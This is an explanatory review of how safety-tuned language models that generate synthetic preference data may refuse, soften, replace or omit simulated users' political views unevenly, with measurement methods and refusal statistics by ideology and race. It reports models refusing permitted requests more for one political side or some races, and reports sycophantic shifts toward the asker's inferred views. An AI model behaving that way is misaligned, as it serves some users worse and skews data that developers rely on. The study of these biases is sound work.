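# Political asymmetry in synthetic preference data written by safety-trained language models

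## How do language models produce preference data for users who do not exist?

Synthetic preference data is a collection of choices that a language model makes on behalf of invented people. Developers use it to train and test AI assistants that adapt to individual users. The model that writes the data, called the generator, receives a description of a person, called the persona, and produces the answers or choices that person would supposedly give. The generator is usually a chat model that has gone through safety tuning, which trains it to refuse or avoid content its developer judges harmful. Some political opinions are close to what a developer would judge harmful. If a generator refuses, softens or replaces some simulated users' opinions more than others', the data will misrepresent those users more, and a system that learns from it may serve people like them worse. Researchers have to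 test each generator to establish whether this happens, how strongly and in which direction.

A chat assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Much of the training that follows relies on preference pairs, each of which contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that somebody liked better. Nobody can label every answer an assistant might give, so developers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The developers then adjust the assistant toward high-scoring answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, but they depend on the same labels.

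In the usual setup, a single reward model learns from everyone's preference pairs. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about gun control and 60 prefer the first. The reward model learns to score the first answer somewhat higher and applies that score to all 100 people. It would learn the same score if all 100 leaned slightly toward the first answer. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), standard pipelines treat such disagreement as noise.

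A pluralistic reward model keeps separate scores for different users or groups. Training a full model for each person is impractical, since each would typically need thousands of labelled pairs. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that people's tastes share a structure. Their method learns a handful of base scores, which may track qualities such as formality or length, and gives each user their own weights on them. It estimates a new user's weights from their answers to 10 to 20 comparison questions, then uses the weighted sum of the base scores as that user's reward. The base scores come from the training data, so they can only represent differences that the data contains. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* cites conflicting results on whether personalised models beat average ones.

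### Why developers simulate users

Training a pluralistic reward model requires many labels from each person and a record of who gave each one. *EpiPersona* (2026) calls such data exceedingly difficult to collect and names only Arena and PRISM among the few public datasets that qualify. PRISM holds ratings of model answers from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, but *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% of them are white and more than 40% come from the United States or Britain. PRISM's participants also do not overlap on prompts, which was an obstacle for Shenfeld and colleagues, whose method needs several people to judge the same pair of answers.

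*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that privacy and consent also make it hard to release real conversations. And a team testing a new model cannot easily ask the original participants what they think of its answers, whereas a simulated user is always available.

Synthetic comparisons are also much cheaper than human ones. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. They trained three small models on each kind of data. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on general helpfulness. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. These are strong reasons to simulate users, but the researchers measured helpfulness by an AI judge's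 average verdict, which would not show whether the synthetic data served most users well and a minority badly.

### The PERSONA recipe

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) devised a procedure in *PERSONA* that much later work borrows from. They wanted a test bed for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI systems serve people whose values conflict. They built 1,586 American personas and used them with 3,868 prompts to produce 317,200 preference pairs, using OpenAI's GPT-4 for most of the writing.

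Each persona begins with individual records from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau, which keeps attributes such as age, income and race in realistic proportions. GPT-4 checked the combinations and removed about 8.5% as inconsistent. The team then added personality scores in line with published distributions, picked quirks and core values from a hand-made list, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended fields. The 33 attributes include religion, ideology and political views. The survey does not cover these three, so they must have been added later, and matching the census on age or race does not ensure that the personas' politics are realistic. Published examples include a 73-year-old retired manager from the Philippines, a liberal and a Democrat who gardens, and a ten-year-old girl whose ideology is "Believes in fairness and kindness".

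The prompts come from PRISM, so real people wrote them. Castricato and colleagues dropped very short prompts and prompts without a question mark. They then had GPT-4 classify the rest by whether they were controversial, and kept only the controversial ones. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 prompts. The team paired prompts with personas at random, because a model trained on data where each group asked only its typical questions might learn to predict opinions from the topic.

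GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the persona. Castricato and colleagues regard this as the answer for a "representative" user. GPT-4 then receives the persona, criticises the answer from that person's standpoint and rewrites it. The instructions for this step state that the person prefers short answers, require a rewrite shorter than the original, forbid any reference to the persona's exact attributes, and ask for a revision that stays "subtle and indirect". This wording will tend to mute blunt opinions on either side, before safety tuning has any effect. It also makes the two answers differ in length as well as outlook, so a reward model could learn to favour short answers instead of learning values.

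The team assumed that the persona prefers the rewrite and labeled each pair accordingly. To check this assumption, they had a model play the persona and compare the two answers, and the model chose the rewrite 96% of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona.

That 96% is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts of the profiles, wrote both answers and also served as the evaluator. A misconception about some kind of person can therefore pass through every stage undetected. Castricato and colleagues used one model throughout to keep differences in model capability out of the data, and to let others test against the same simulated preferences that had generated it. A second problem would remain even with a different evaluator. A persona might want immigration almost stopped, while the first answer favours more immigration and the rewrite recommends a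 balance. The rewrite rightly wins, but neither answer expresses the persona's view.

Castricato and colleagues used human participants in one validation study. They recruited 80 people through the online study platform Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant answered ten questions by choosing the response the persona would prefer, after being told to set aside their own preferences. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. GPT-4's agreement with the participants mostly fell between 0.6 and 0.8, which is usually considered substantial. However, the study describes Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large as agreeing with people more closely than GPT-4 did.

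Participants did not have to belong to the group they portrayed. A secular city-dweller imitating a rural evangelical may well choose what GPT-4 chooses in the same role, because both draw on the same stereotype. The study measured whether GPT-4 and crowdworkers agree on how such a person would decide, and both could be wrong. Castricato and colleagues warn that role-play may work less well for underrepresented or marginalised groups.

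### How later work reused it

Shenfeld and colleagues used the PERSONA protocol to work around the lack of overlap in PRISM. They kept the human prompts and had a language model simulate 50 preferences for each. A result "on PRISM" can therefore combine prompts from real people with preferences from a language model. For a second dataset, they defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each and gave every simulated user two traits, which produced 84 users. They then tested the base scores learned from those users on 28 volunteers, who preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time.

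Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, generated more than a million simulated preferences. Their Roleplay dataset has 1,500 personas, which they expanded from age, location and gender. To produce the answers, a model lists several viewpoints on a question and writes an answer from each, which differs from the method in PERSONA. A model given the persona then picks between answers. The answers come from several models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B.

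Short personas caused trouble because a profile that never mentions food gives no basis for choosing between a vegan recipe and a steakhouse. In such cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the profile so that later choices would agree with it. This made the labels far more consistent. Their entropy, a measure of randomness that is 0.69 for a coin toss, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. This consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because the added trait began as a random pick. In a study with 50 real participants, Singh and colleagues' personalised answers beat those of the unpersonalised model 68% of the time. However, their experiments excluded value-based topics and covered matters such as travel, where they expected any amplified bias to be benign, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on abortion or policing.

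Other teams have since built on the Roleplay data. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that AI simulators predict some people's preferences more accurately than others', and ask whose real opinions a developer with a limited budget should collect. A political skew would produce this kind of unequal error. However, their Roleplay experiments use the dataset's own synthetic labels in place of human opinion. Part of the work also uses OpinionQA, a collection of real survey answers.

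Reward models offer an alternative to role-play for simulating users. *PersonalLLM* reports that prompting a model with personas yields preferences more uniform than those of real people, and it instead builds each simulated user as a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. These users' preferences are more varied, but they can only reflect what the ten reward models already score. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) trains and tests a personalised reward model on these mixtures and on a few even simpler artificial users, with no live participants.

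Among the recent large datasets, PLURAL comes closest to political opinion. Agarwal and colleagues start from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries, and select 100 from each of 20 countries. A generator receives one respondent's demographics and survey answers, then writes a scenario, a reply that fits the person's stated values and a reply that takes a contrasting stance. The dataset contains about 500,000 such triplets. The team chooses at random among three generators, GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2, to dilute the tendencies of any one of them.

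Agarwal and colleagues also checked how well the generated data preserved the original opinions. A simple classifier choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country in 89% of cases from the survey answers and 78% from the generated data, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of that drop may be because the two sources were encoded differently. The spread of opinion within each country also stayed close to the original. The results are encouraging for national differences, but neither test compares political sides.

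Far larger sets of personas now exist. Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes roughly 53 million personas for seven countries. The chip maker NVIDIA uses them in training its Nemotron language models.

### Where a political view can get lost

A political view can disappear from any of these pipelines at four points: when a model writes the user's profile, when it writes the candidate answers, when it chooses between them, and when the builders filter the result. The view might belong to a simulated user who wants immigration almost stopped, or to one who wants to abolish the police.

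A generator that fills in their profiles may describe both as moderates concerned about public safety. PLURAL guards against this by supplying real survey answers, but many builders have no such data. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that use synthetic personas, found that 43% of the studies targeted an undifferentiated general population and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

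Even with accurate profiles, the generator may refuse to argue for abolishing the police, or weaken the case for closing the border by adding many objections. This can happen in each extra round of writing. In PLURAL, the generator drafts short replies and then expands them into the longer style of an assistant. It is instructed to keep the stance, but a chat model's usual caution could return during the expansion.

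The model playing the user can pick a milder answer even when a faithful one is available. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) splits up the work that PERSONA gave to GPT-4 alone. One role writes the profile, another plays the user, and three judges decide the labels by majority vote. The vote corrects an error made by one judge, but not one shared by two. Ma and colleagues infer preferences from simulated conversations instead of asking for an explicit choice. They treat a follow-up request from the user as dissatisfaction and silence as approval, so a simulated user who is too agreeable to object will be counted as satisfied.

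Filters then remove some of the remaining data. PERSONA's consistency check could discard unusual personas that match real people. Singh and colleagues removed labels that changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and regenerated data when simulated users disagreed too much. Regenerating is reasonable for travel tips, but data on immigration or policing ought to record strong disagreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark with 1,000 synthetic personas, screens for stereotypes and harmful content. Depending on its definition of harm, such a screen could remove more of the border restrictionist's answers or more of the police abolitionist's. An outsider would struggle to find out which, because deleted rows, unlike refusals, leave no visible trace in a dataset.

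## What counts as an asymmetry, and how can it be measured?

A generator sanitizes a simulated user when it refuses to express, softens, replaces or omits a view the user would hold. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) uses "sanitized" in a similar sense, to describe simulated survey answers that vary less than real people's attitudes.

A refusal is the easiest form to notice. A developer asks for a message from an activist who wants to abolish the police, and the generator replies that it cannot write one. Softening keeps the direction of a view but lowers its strength, so a man who wants immigration almost stopped asks only that it slow to a more manageable pace. Substitution gives the user a different view, as when a churchgoer who opposes same-sex marriage explains that her faith has taught her to support it. Omission leaves the view out of an answer that otherwise reads normally. For example,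 a tenant who thinks the state should seize large landlords' property describes her politics by talking about bus fares and school meals, and never mentions landlords.

On an opinion scale from 1 to 5, softening might turn a 5 into a 4, and substitution might turn it into a 2. Refusals and omissions produce no number, so a researcher who only averages the answers will miss them. A model can also show one of these behaviors often and another rarely. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that five commercial models refused at most 10% of requests to help with one side of a political question, but volunteered hedges or counterarguments in 27% to 42% of cases. It treats the counterarguments as largely a matter of style, which is reasonable for an assistant, but they count as softening in a text that should be an opinionated user's own words.

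Sanitization is asymmetric when it is stronger for one political or cultural side than for another, measured against real people on each side. Comparing the simulated sides only with each other can mislead. For example, if real conservatives feel strongly about a question and real liberals do not, a generator that gives both sides equally mild opinions misrepresents only the conservatives, even though it appears to treat both sides the same.

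### Patterns that resemble an asymmetry

A model's default lean is the political position it expresses when it is not given a persona. A model that favours higher taxes by default may still write a libertarian persona accurately, and a model with centrist defaults may turn both left-wing and right-wing radicals into centrists. Default lean could cause asymmetric sanitization by influencing how the model writes personas, but a test without personas cannot show whether it does.

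Caricature overstates a group's views, whereas softening understates them. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the features that set a group apart. It compares a model's answers when simulating a persona with two reference sets from the same model: answers on the same topic from an unspecified person, and statements by the persona on no particular topic. If a classifier cannot tell the persona's answers from the unspecified person's, the method finds no caricature. Otherwise it scores the answers from 0, for text that resembles the unspecified person's answers, to 1, for text that resembles the persona's statements on no particular topic. A high score means that the answers reflect the persona's identity more than the topic. It does not establish that the portrayal is more extreme than real members of the group, because the method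 uses no data from real people.

Comparing synthetic responses with a survey can show whether a generator exaggerates or understates partisan feeling. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), agents with full partisan personas showed a wider gap in feelings toward the two American parties than real survey respondents did. Removing a marker of affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) from the personas narrowed the gap to the survey's level, and removing more items narrowed it below that level. The same generator can therefore exaggerate or understate partisan feeling, depending on what the persona contains.

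A generator can also get a group's average right while making its members too similar. In one dataset that *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examines, the model's answers typically had about half the standard deviation of the human answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses the variation ratio, the share of a group that does not give the group's most common answer. The ratio was below 5% in 80% of the subgroups that GPT-4 simulated, compared with 30% of the real subgroups.

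Loss of variety and caricature can occur together. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one participant in the European Social Survey. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. People with the same profile often disagree, but the models mostly gave the answer typical of the profile. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same combination for American parties, with simulated publics more polarized than real ones but less varied within each party.

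A general pull toward the middle can produce unequal losses without any political cause. Suppose a generator moves every simulated user a quarter of the way toward the midpoint, 3. A conservative group with a true average of 4.2 drops by 0.3, while a liberal group with a true average of 2.6 rises by only 0.1, because the conservatives started further from the middle. Researchers can check for this by also expressing each group's loss as a share of its distance from the midpoint. In this example, the share is 25% for both groups.

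### The asker and the character

Accommodation, also called sycophancy, is a model's shift toward the views it attributes to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) moved six left-leaning models right of centre by having the asker claim to be a conservative Republican. Such experiments are easy to mistake for simulations, because both put a political profile in front of a question. The profile describes the person asking in a test of accommodation and the character the model should play in a simulation.

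*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) opened its prompts with biographies such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", followed by a stated ideology and a survey question. The models answered as themselves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 gave self-described liberals and conservatives answers that differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, while the difference for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B was 1.48. The smaller gap is better for an assistant that should give everyone the same account of an issue, but even 1.48 would be far too small for a generator playing liberals and conservatives who are really 2.4 points apart. Anyone who reads these results as simulations would therefore mistake a model's resistance to flattering users for sanitization.

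*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tested both framings on six commercial models, using prompts that described German politicians and began with either "I am" or "You are". The researchers expected the models to stay closer to their default positions under "I am". They saw no notable difference, although the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's identity and the model's assigned role separately. In the five models tested with roles, the role changed the starting position but had little effect on how far the user's identity or opinion then moved it, so both influences can act on the same answer.

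Some prompts leave it unclear whether a profile describes someone the model should simulate or the user it is talking to. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, supplied group membership in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Only the third explicitly makes the task role-play. A base model will probably continue a first-person biography as the same speaker, while a chat model may treat it as a message from its user. The same prompt could therefore test simulation in the base model and accommodation in the chat model.

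Pipelines for synthetic preference data often need models both to write for a particular user and to answer as that user. In the PERSONA recipe, GPT-4 rewrites an answer for the person described in a profile, and a model then plays that person to choose between the two answers. The rewrite may be too bland to serve the user, or the choice may misrepresent them, so each step needs its own test.

### Refusal rates

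The simplest measure is the share of requests that the generator refuses for each side's simulated users. The requests must have the same format, because format alone can change the refusal rate. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Google's Gemini refused 98% of brief German-language questions about Swiss referendums but only 13% with full context. Researchers should also record the result of the first attempt. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues resubmitted failed biography prompts up to five times, which yields more opinions to analyse, but a developer who generates each text once would not recover the texts refused on the first attempt.

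Refusals also distort the average of the remaining answers. If 100 simulated conservatives matched real ones, 40 would answer 5, 40 would answer 4 and 20 would answer 3, for an average of 4.2. If the generator refuses to speak for 20 of those who would answer 5, the other 80 average 4.0. The group then looks more moderate, even though every answer in the data is accurate. Scoring the refusals as 3, the midpoint, lowers the average further, to 3.8.

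Researchers disagree about how to score refusals. Santurkar and colleagues leave them out and compare refusal rates separately, whereas Batzner and colleagues count them as neutral. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) treats them as missing in its main results and reports estimates under both codings. Counting refusals as neutral is defensible when a user reads the response, because a both-sides answer may come across as centrist. In a synthetic dataset, refused rows usually disappear, so leaving them out of the average and reporting the refusal rate alongside it comes closer to what a reward model would learn from.

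### The distance between two sets of answers

To compare whole distributions of answers, many researchers use the Wasserstein distance. Picture 100 simulated answers as counters on a scale from 1 to 5, where moving one counter by one step costs 1. The distance is the lowest total cost of rearranging the counters to match the real answers, divided by 100. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, gives the general formula:

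W = min Σ T(i, j) × d(i, j)

T(i, j) is the share of answers that moves from position i to position j, and d(i, j) is the distance between the positions. The minimum is over all ways of turning one distribution into the other. For a five-point scale with equal steps, the formula reduces to a sum:

W = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

F(k) is the share of real people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the same share for simulated people.

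Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers have an order. If every person answers "A great deal", a model that always picks "A fair amount" is closer to their answers than one that always picks "Not at all". Measures that ignore the order would give both models the same score.

The table applies the formula to the conservatives from the refusal example and to three invented simulations of them. A 5 is the most conservative answer. The last column gives shrinkage, which is how far the simulated average falls short of the real one.

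| Group | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average | Wasserstein distance | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conservatives | 20% | 40% | 40% | 4.2 | – | – |
| Softened | 40% | 60% | 0% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Caricatured | 0% | 20% | 80% | 4.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Too similar | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The softened and caricatured groups have the same Wasserstein distance, although their errors are in opposite directions. Shrinkage distinguishes them but gives the third group a perfect score despite its missing variety, so a researcher needs both measures.

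A distance also has to be compared with something. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) computes the distance for each demographic group and also reports the distance between real people and random answers. A useful simulation should have a smaller distance than that. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also reports the distance between two samples of real people, which is about the best result one could expect.

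Hung shows that small samples also bias the distance upward, because two samples from the same population almost never match exactly and the distance cannot fall below zero. If a dataset has 500 simulated liberals and 50 simulated conservatives, the distance will tend to be larger for the conservatives through chance alone. Bootstrapping, which resamples the existing answers to estimate uncertainty, does not remove this bias. Hung instead recommends a permutation baseline. The researcher pools the real and simulated answers, shuffles the labels and recalculates the distance many times to estimate how large it would be if both sets of answers came from the same population.

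### A signed shrinkage score

Comparing shrinkage between political sides requires subtracting in opposite directions. For conservatives, who are at the high end of the scale, shrinkage is the real average minus the simulated one, and for liberals, who are at the low end, it is the reverse. A positive score then means that the simulated group is more moderate than the real one, and a negative score means that it is more extreme.

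Suppose real conservatives average 4.2 and simulated ones 3.6, while real liberals average 1.8 and simulated ones 1.9.

- Conservative shrinkage: 4.2 − 3.6 = 0.6
- Liberal shrinkage: 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1
- Asymmetry: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

A negative asymmetry would mean the liberals had lost more. Suchecki and Florès use a related score, the simulated average minus the real one, divided by the standard deviation of the real answers so that questions with different scales can be compared. In the table, the real conservatives' standard deviation is about 0.75, so the softened group's shift is −0.8. When comparing two sides, dividing both shifts by the same standard deviation is safer, because otherwise the side whose members agree more with one another will get a larger score for the same movement.

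A uniform shift can produce the same asymmetry score as uneven softening. If both groups moved 0.25 points to the left, the conservatives would fall to 3.95 and the liberals to 1.55. Their shrinkage scores would be 0.25 and −0.25, so the asymmetry would again be 0.5. This generator would have softened the conservatives and exaggerated the liberals by equal amounts, whereas the generator in the main example softened the conservatives heavily and the liberals slightly. Researchers therefore have to publish both groups' scores along with the difference.

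Comparing the chat model with its base model indicates how much of the asymmetry arose in post-training. If the base model's shrinkage is 0.3 for conservatives and 0.2 for liberals, its asymmetry is 0.1, and post-training accounts for the other 0.4. That 0.4 includes the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning as well as safety tuning, so researchers cannot attribute it to safety tuning specifically. To isolate the effect of one stage, they would need copies of the model from before and after it.

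The 0.4 does not depend on the human data, because the real averages cancel in the subtraction. It reflects only the shifts during post-training, which moved the simulated conservatives from 3.9 to 3.6 and the simulated liberals from 2.0 to 1.9. A researcher without a survey could measure this leftward movement, but could not tell whether it made the portrayals less accurate. In the example, it moved the simulated conservatives further from the average for real conservatives and the simulated liberals closer to the average for real liberals.

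Measuring differences this small requires large samples. With 100 independent answers in each simulated group and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of 0.2, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.8. With 1,000 answers per group, the interval narrows to roughly 0.28 to 0.52.

### Where measurements go wrong

The most basic mistake is to have no human baseline, or an unsuitable one. The baseline should consist of real people's answers to the same question, from the same country and period. Official party positions are a poor substitute, because a party's voters may be divided on a policy that the party fully supports.

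The answer format also affects the measurement. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with short free-text ones across seven open-weight models, and the two fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of matched cases. Synthetic preference data consists largely of free text, so a multiple-choice test can miss much of the softening, such as when a simulated user selects "strongly oppose" and then writes three sentences of qualifications.

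A judge has to score free text, which adds another source of error. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used three language models to classify answers as for, against or neutral. Each pair agreed on 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' answers but only 40% to 58% of the closed models' answers. A stance score can also miss what a text leaves out. Fu and colleagues therefore had their judges flag specific faults as well, including hedging unevenly and omitting one side's arguments.

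Unmatched questions can create an asymmetry or hide one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". For open-weight models, changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs. A test that uses liberal vocabulary in questions about conservative views will therefore partly measure the effect of the vocabulary. The views must also be comparably strong. A request to defend mass deportation should not be paired with a request to defend a slightly higher minimum wage, which is a milder position.

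A 2026 Washington Post test illustrates how much such choices matter, although it measured default lean and used no personas. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put political questions from a Stanford and Dartmouth study to several models. The instructions limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and prohibited giving "the essay" a title. Schaul marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers.

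A re-analysis later that year obtained a similar result with the same instructions, then removed them in stages. The share of left-only answers fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the instructions. The re-analysis then dropped questions on which one side's answer was a fringe position, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. It kept only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. On these questions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 15.8% of the time and both sides 81.1% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of left-only answers fell from 38% with the full instructions to zero.

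A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument, so much of the original 80% came from the format. But under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions still showed at least a slight preference for the left, often while presenting both sides. The same answers can therefore look mostly balanced or mostly left-leaning, depending on whether they are scored by which arguments they include or which they favour.

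Dropping fringe questions makes sense when testing an assistant's own balance, but a test of simulated users needs them, because real people hold fringe views and a safety-tuned generator may sanitize those the most. A better approach is to include unpopular positions from both sides and match them by support. If 10% of Republicans hold the right-wing view, about 10% of Democrats should hold its left-wing counterpart. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* raises the further objection that some right-leaning positions in the newspaper test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. That may justify an assistant in declining to endorse them, but a simulated user should be wrong about climate science as often as real people in the simulated group are.

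## Do models refuse users on one political side more often?

Some models do. In one large test, three chat models declined to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones, by 9 to 13 percentage points. Most of the other models in that test rarely refused anyone, and in a separate test on abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 refused strong conservatives less often than other users. Nearly all of this evidence comes from users who describe themselves to a model. Only a few studies count refusals by a model playing a character, and they find fewer refusals.

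### The POLI-SHIFT biography test

The largest set of figures comes from POLI-SHIFT, the dataset that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built for their biography prompts. Its 2,700 profiles combine three ideologies (liberal, neutral and conservative) with ten races, three genders, six ages and five levels of education. Each profile is followed by each of 116 questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, so each model received about 313,000 prompts. A typical question asks whether the United States should give military assistance to Israel and offers five answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose. The table shows how often the models refused on the first attempt.

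| Model | All profiles | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Most refused topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% | Gaza (59%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | Abortion (72%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | Abortion (23%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | gap under 5 points | | | Abortion (30%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | gap under 5 points | | | Abortion (17%) |
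| Six other open-weight models | under 1% each | – | – | – | – |

The neutral profiles show that the gap between liberal and conservative users arises differently in each of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservative ones, so its gap comes mostly from refusing liberals less. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least, so stating either ideology made a refusal more likely, and stating a conservative one raised the likelihood more. Llama 4 Scout refused neutral users more often than liberals but less often than conservatives.

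More models showed no notable gap than showed one. The six open-weight models that refused under 1% of prompts come from Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. They refused so rarely that any difference between sides would remove almost nothing from a dataset. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also showed no notable gap, but the 5-point threshold is loose for a model that refuses only 2.4% of the time. It could refuse 4% of conservatives and 1% of liberals, a fourfold difference, and still fall below the threshold.

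### Topic and race

Topic changes the refusal rate far more than ideology does. The two Llama models refused most often on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion prompts but only 4.5% of those on Gaza and 2.5% of those on Ukraine. These differences don't explain the ideological gap, because every profile came with the same questions. Both Llama models also showed the gap within every topic. On Gaza, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused 64.9% of conservative profiles and 50.1% of liberal ones.

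Models can also fail to answer other questions. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, asked ten models about energy, immigration and taxes without describing any user. They dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its expected answers were missing in any condition. Claude 4.5 Haiku exceeded this limit in all four studies they replicated, and GPT-4o mini in none.

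Race affected Llama 3.1 8B's refusals even more than ideology did. The model refused 43% of prompts from Indigenous profiles, compared with 25% to 31% for the other nine races. The gap extended to subjects with no obvious connection to the user's background, such as healthcare, where the model refused 24.6% of prompts from Indigenous profiles and 5.5% of those from white ones. On Indigenous rights, however, it refused Indigenous users less often than white, Hispanic or Asian ones.

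The other models did not show the same pattern. Llama 4 Scout refused white profiles most (11.9%), just ahead of Indigenous ones (11.2%), and Claude Haiku 5.5 also refused white profiles most (22.0%). Gender, age and education made much less difference in the Llama models (2 to 6 points). A builder who balances a dataset by ideology alone could therefore still lose more simulated users of one race than another.

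### Missing answers that are not refusals

Whether Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused conservatives more often depends on what counts as a refusal. Its explicit refusals were uncommon and fairly even between the two sides, but after up to five retries 41% of its biography prompts still had no usable rating, including 47% of those with conservative profiles and 37% of those with liberal ones. Most of these responses were overviews of the issue that never chose an option. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues raised the length limit from 15 to 150 tokens, which made no difference, and then excluded the model from their biography results. In synthetic preference data, such an overview would count as an omission.

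Retrying does not solve the problem for every model. After the retries, Claude Haiku 5.5 still had no usable answer for 12% of its biography prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B for 17%. Gaps of this size also weaken conclusions drawn from the usable answers, such as the 0.61-point difference between Haiku's answers to liberals and conservatives. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested that result by filling in the missing answers in the ways that would shrink or widen the difference most. The worst-case range was −0.05 to 1.15, so the missing answers could in principle eliminate the difference.

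That assumption is deliberately extreme. Scoring Haiku's missing answers as neutral instead gave a difference of 0.55, close to the original. The worst-case range was 0.77 to 1.43 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.676 to 0.682 for GPT-6 Luna, which answered almost everything. The same method would suit a test of simulated users, where a researcher also has to guess the answers of characters the model refused to simulate.

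These figures are indirect evidence about simulation, because the profiles describe the person asking rather than a character for the model to play. A refusal here means the model declined to share its own opinion with that person. Role-play could make refusals rarer, because the opinion belongs to a character, or more common, because the model has to write a view that its training discourages.

### A test with a gap in the other direction

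*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* used longer conversations in which a scripted user reveals a position on abortion over several turns, asks whether abortion should be legal, and then presses twice for a direct answer. A response counts as a refusal if the model takes no position, even if it sets out both sides at length.

Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Some of those conservatives received a liberal answer and others a conservative one, so this was not simple favouritism. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 tended to refuse conservatives more often than liberals. The fitted trends imply a gap between the strongest conservatives and the strongest liberals of about 12 points for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, and about 24 points for Mistral. Grok 4.3 showed no gap, and Gemma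 4 refused all 900 times. Claude's tendency to answer conservatives more often disappeared on a second topic, Catalan independence, where it refused 96% of the time whatever the user's position.

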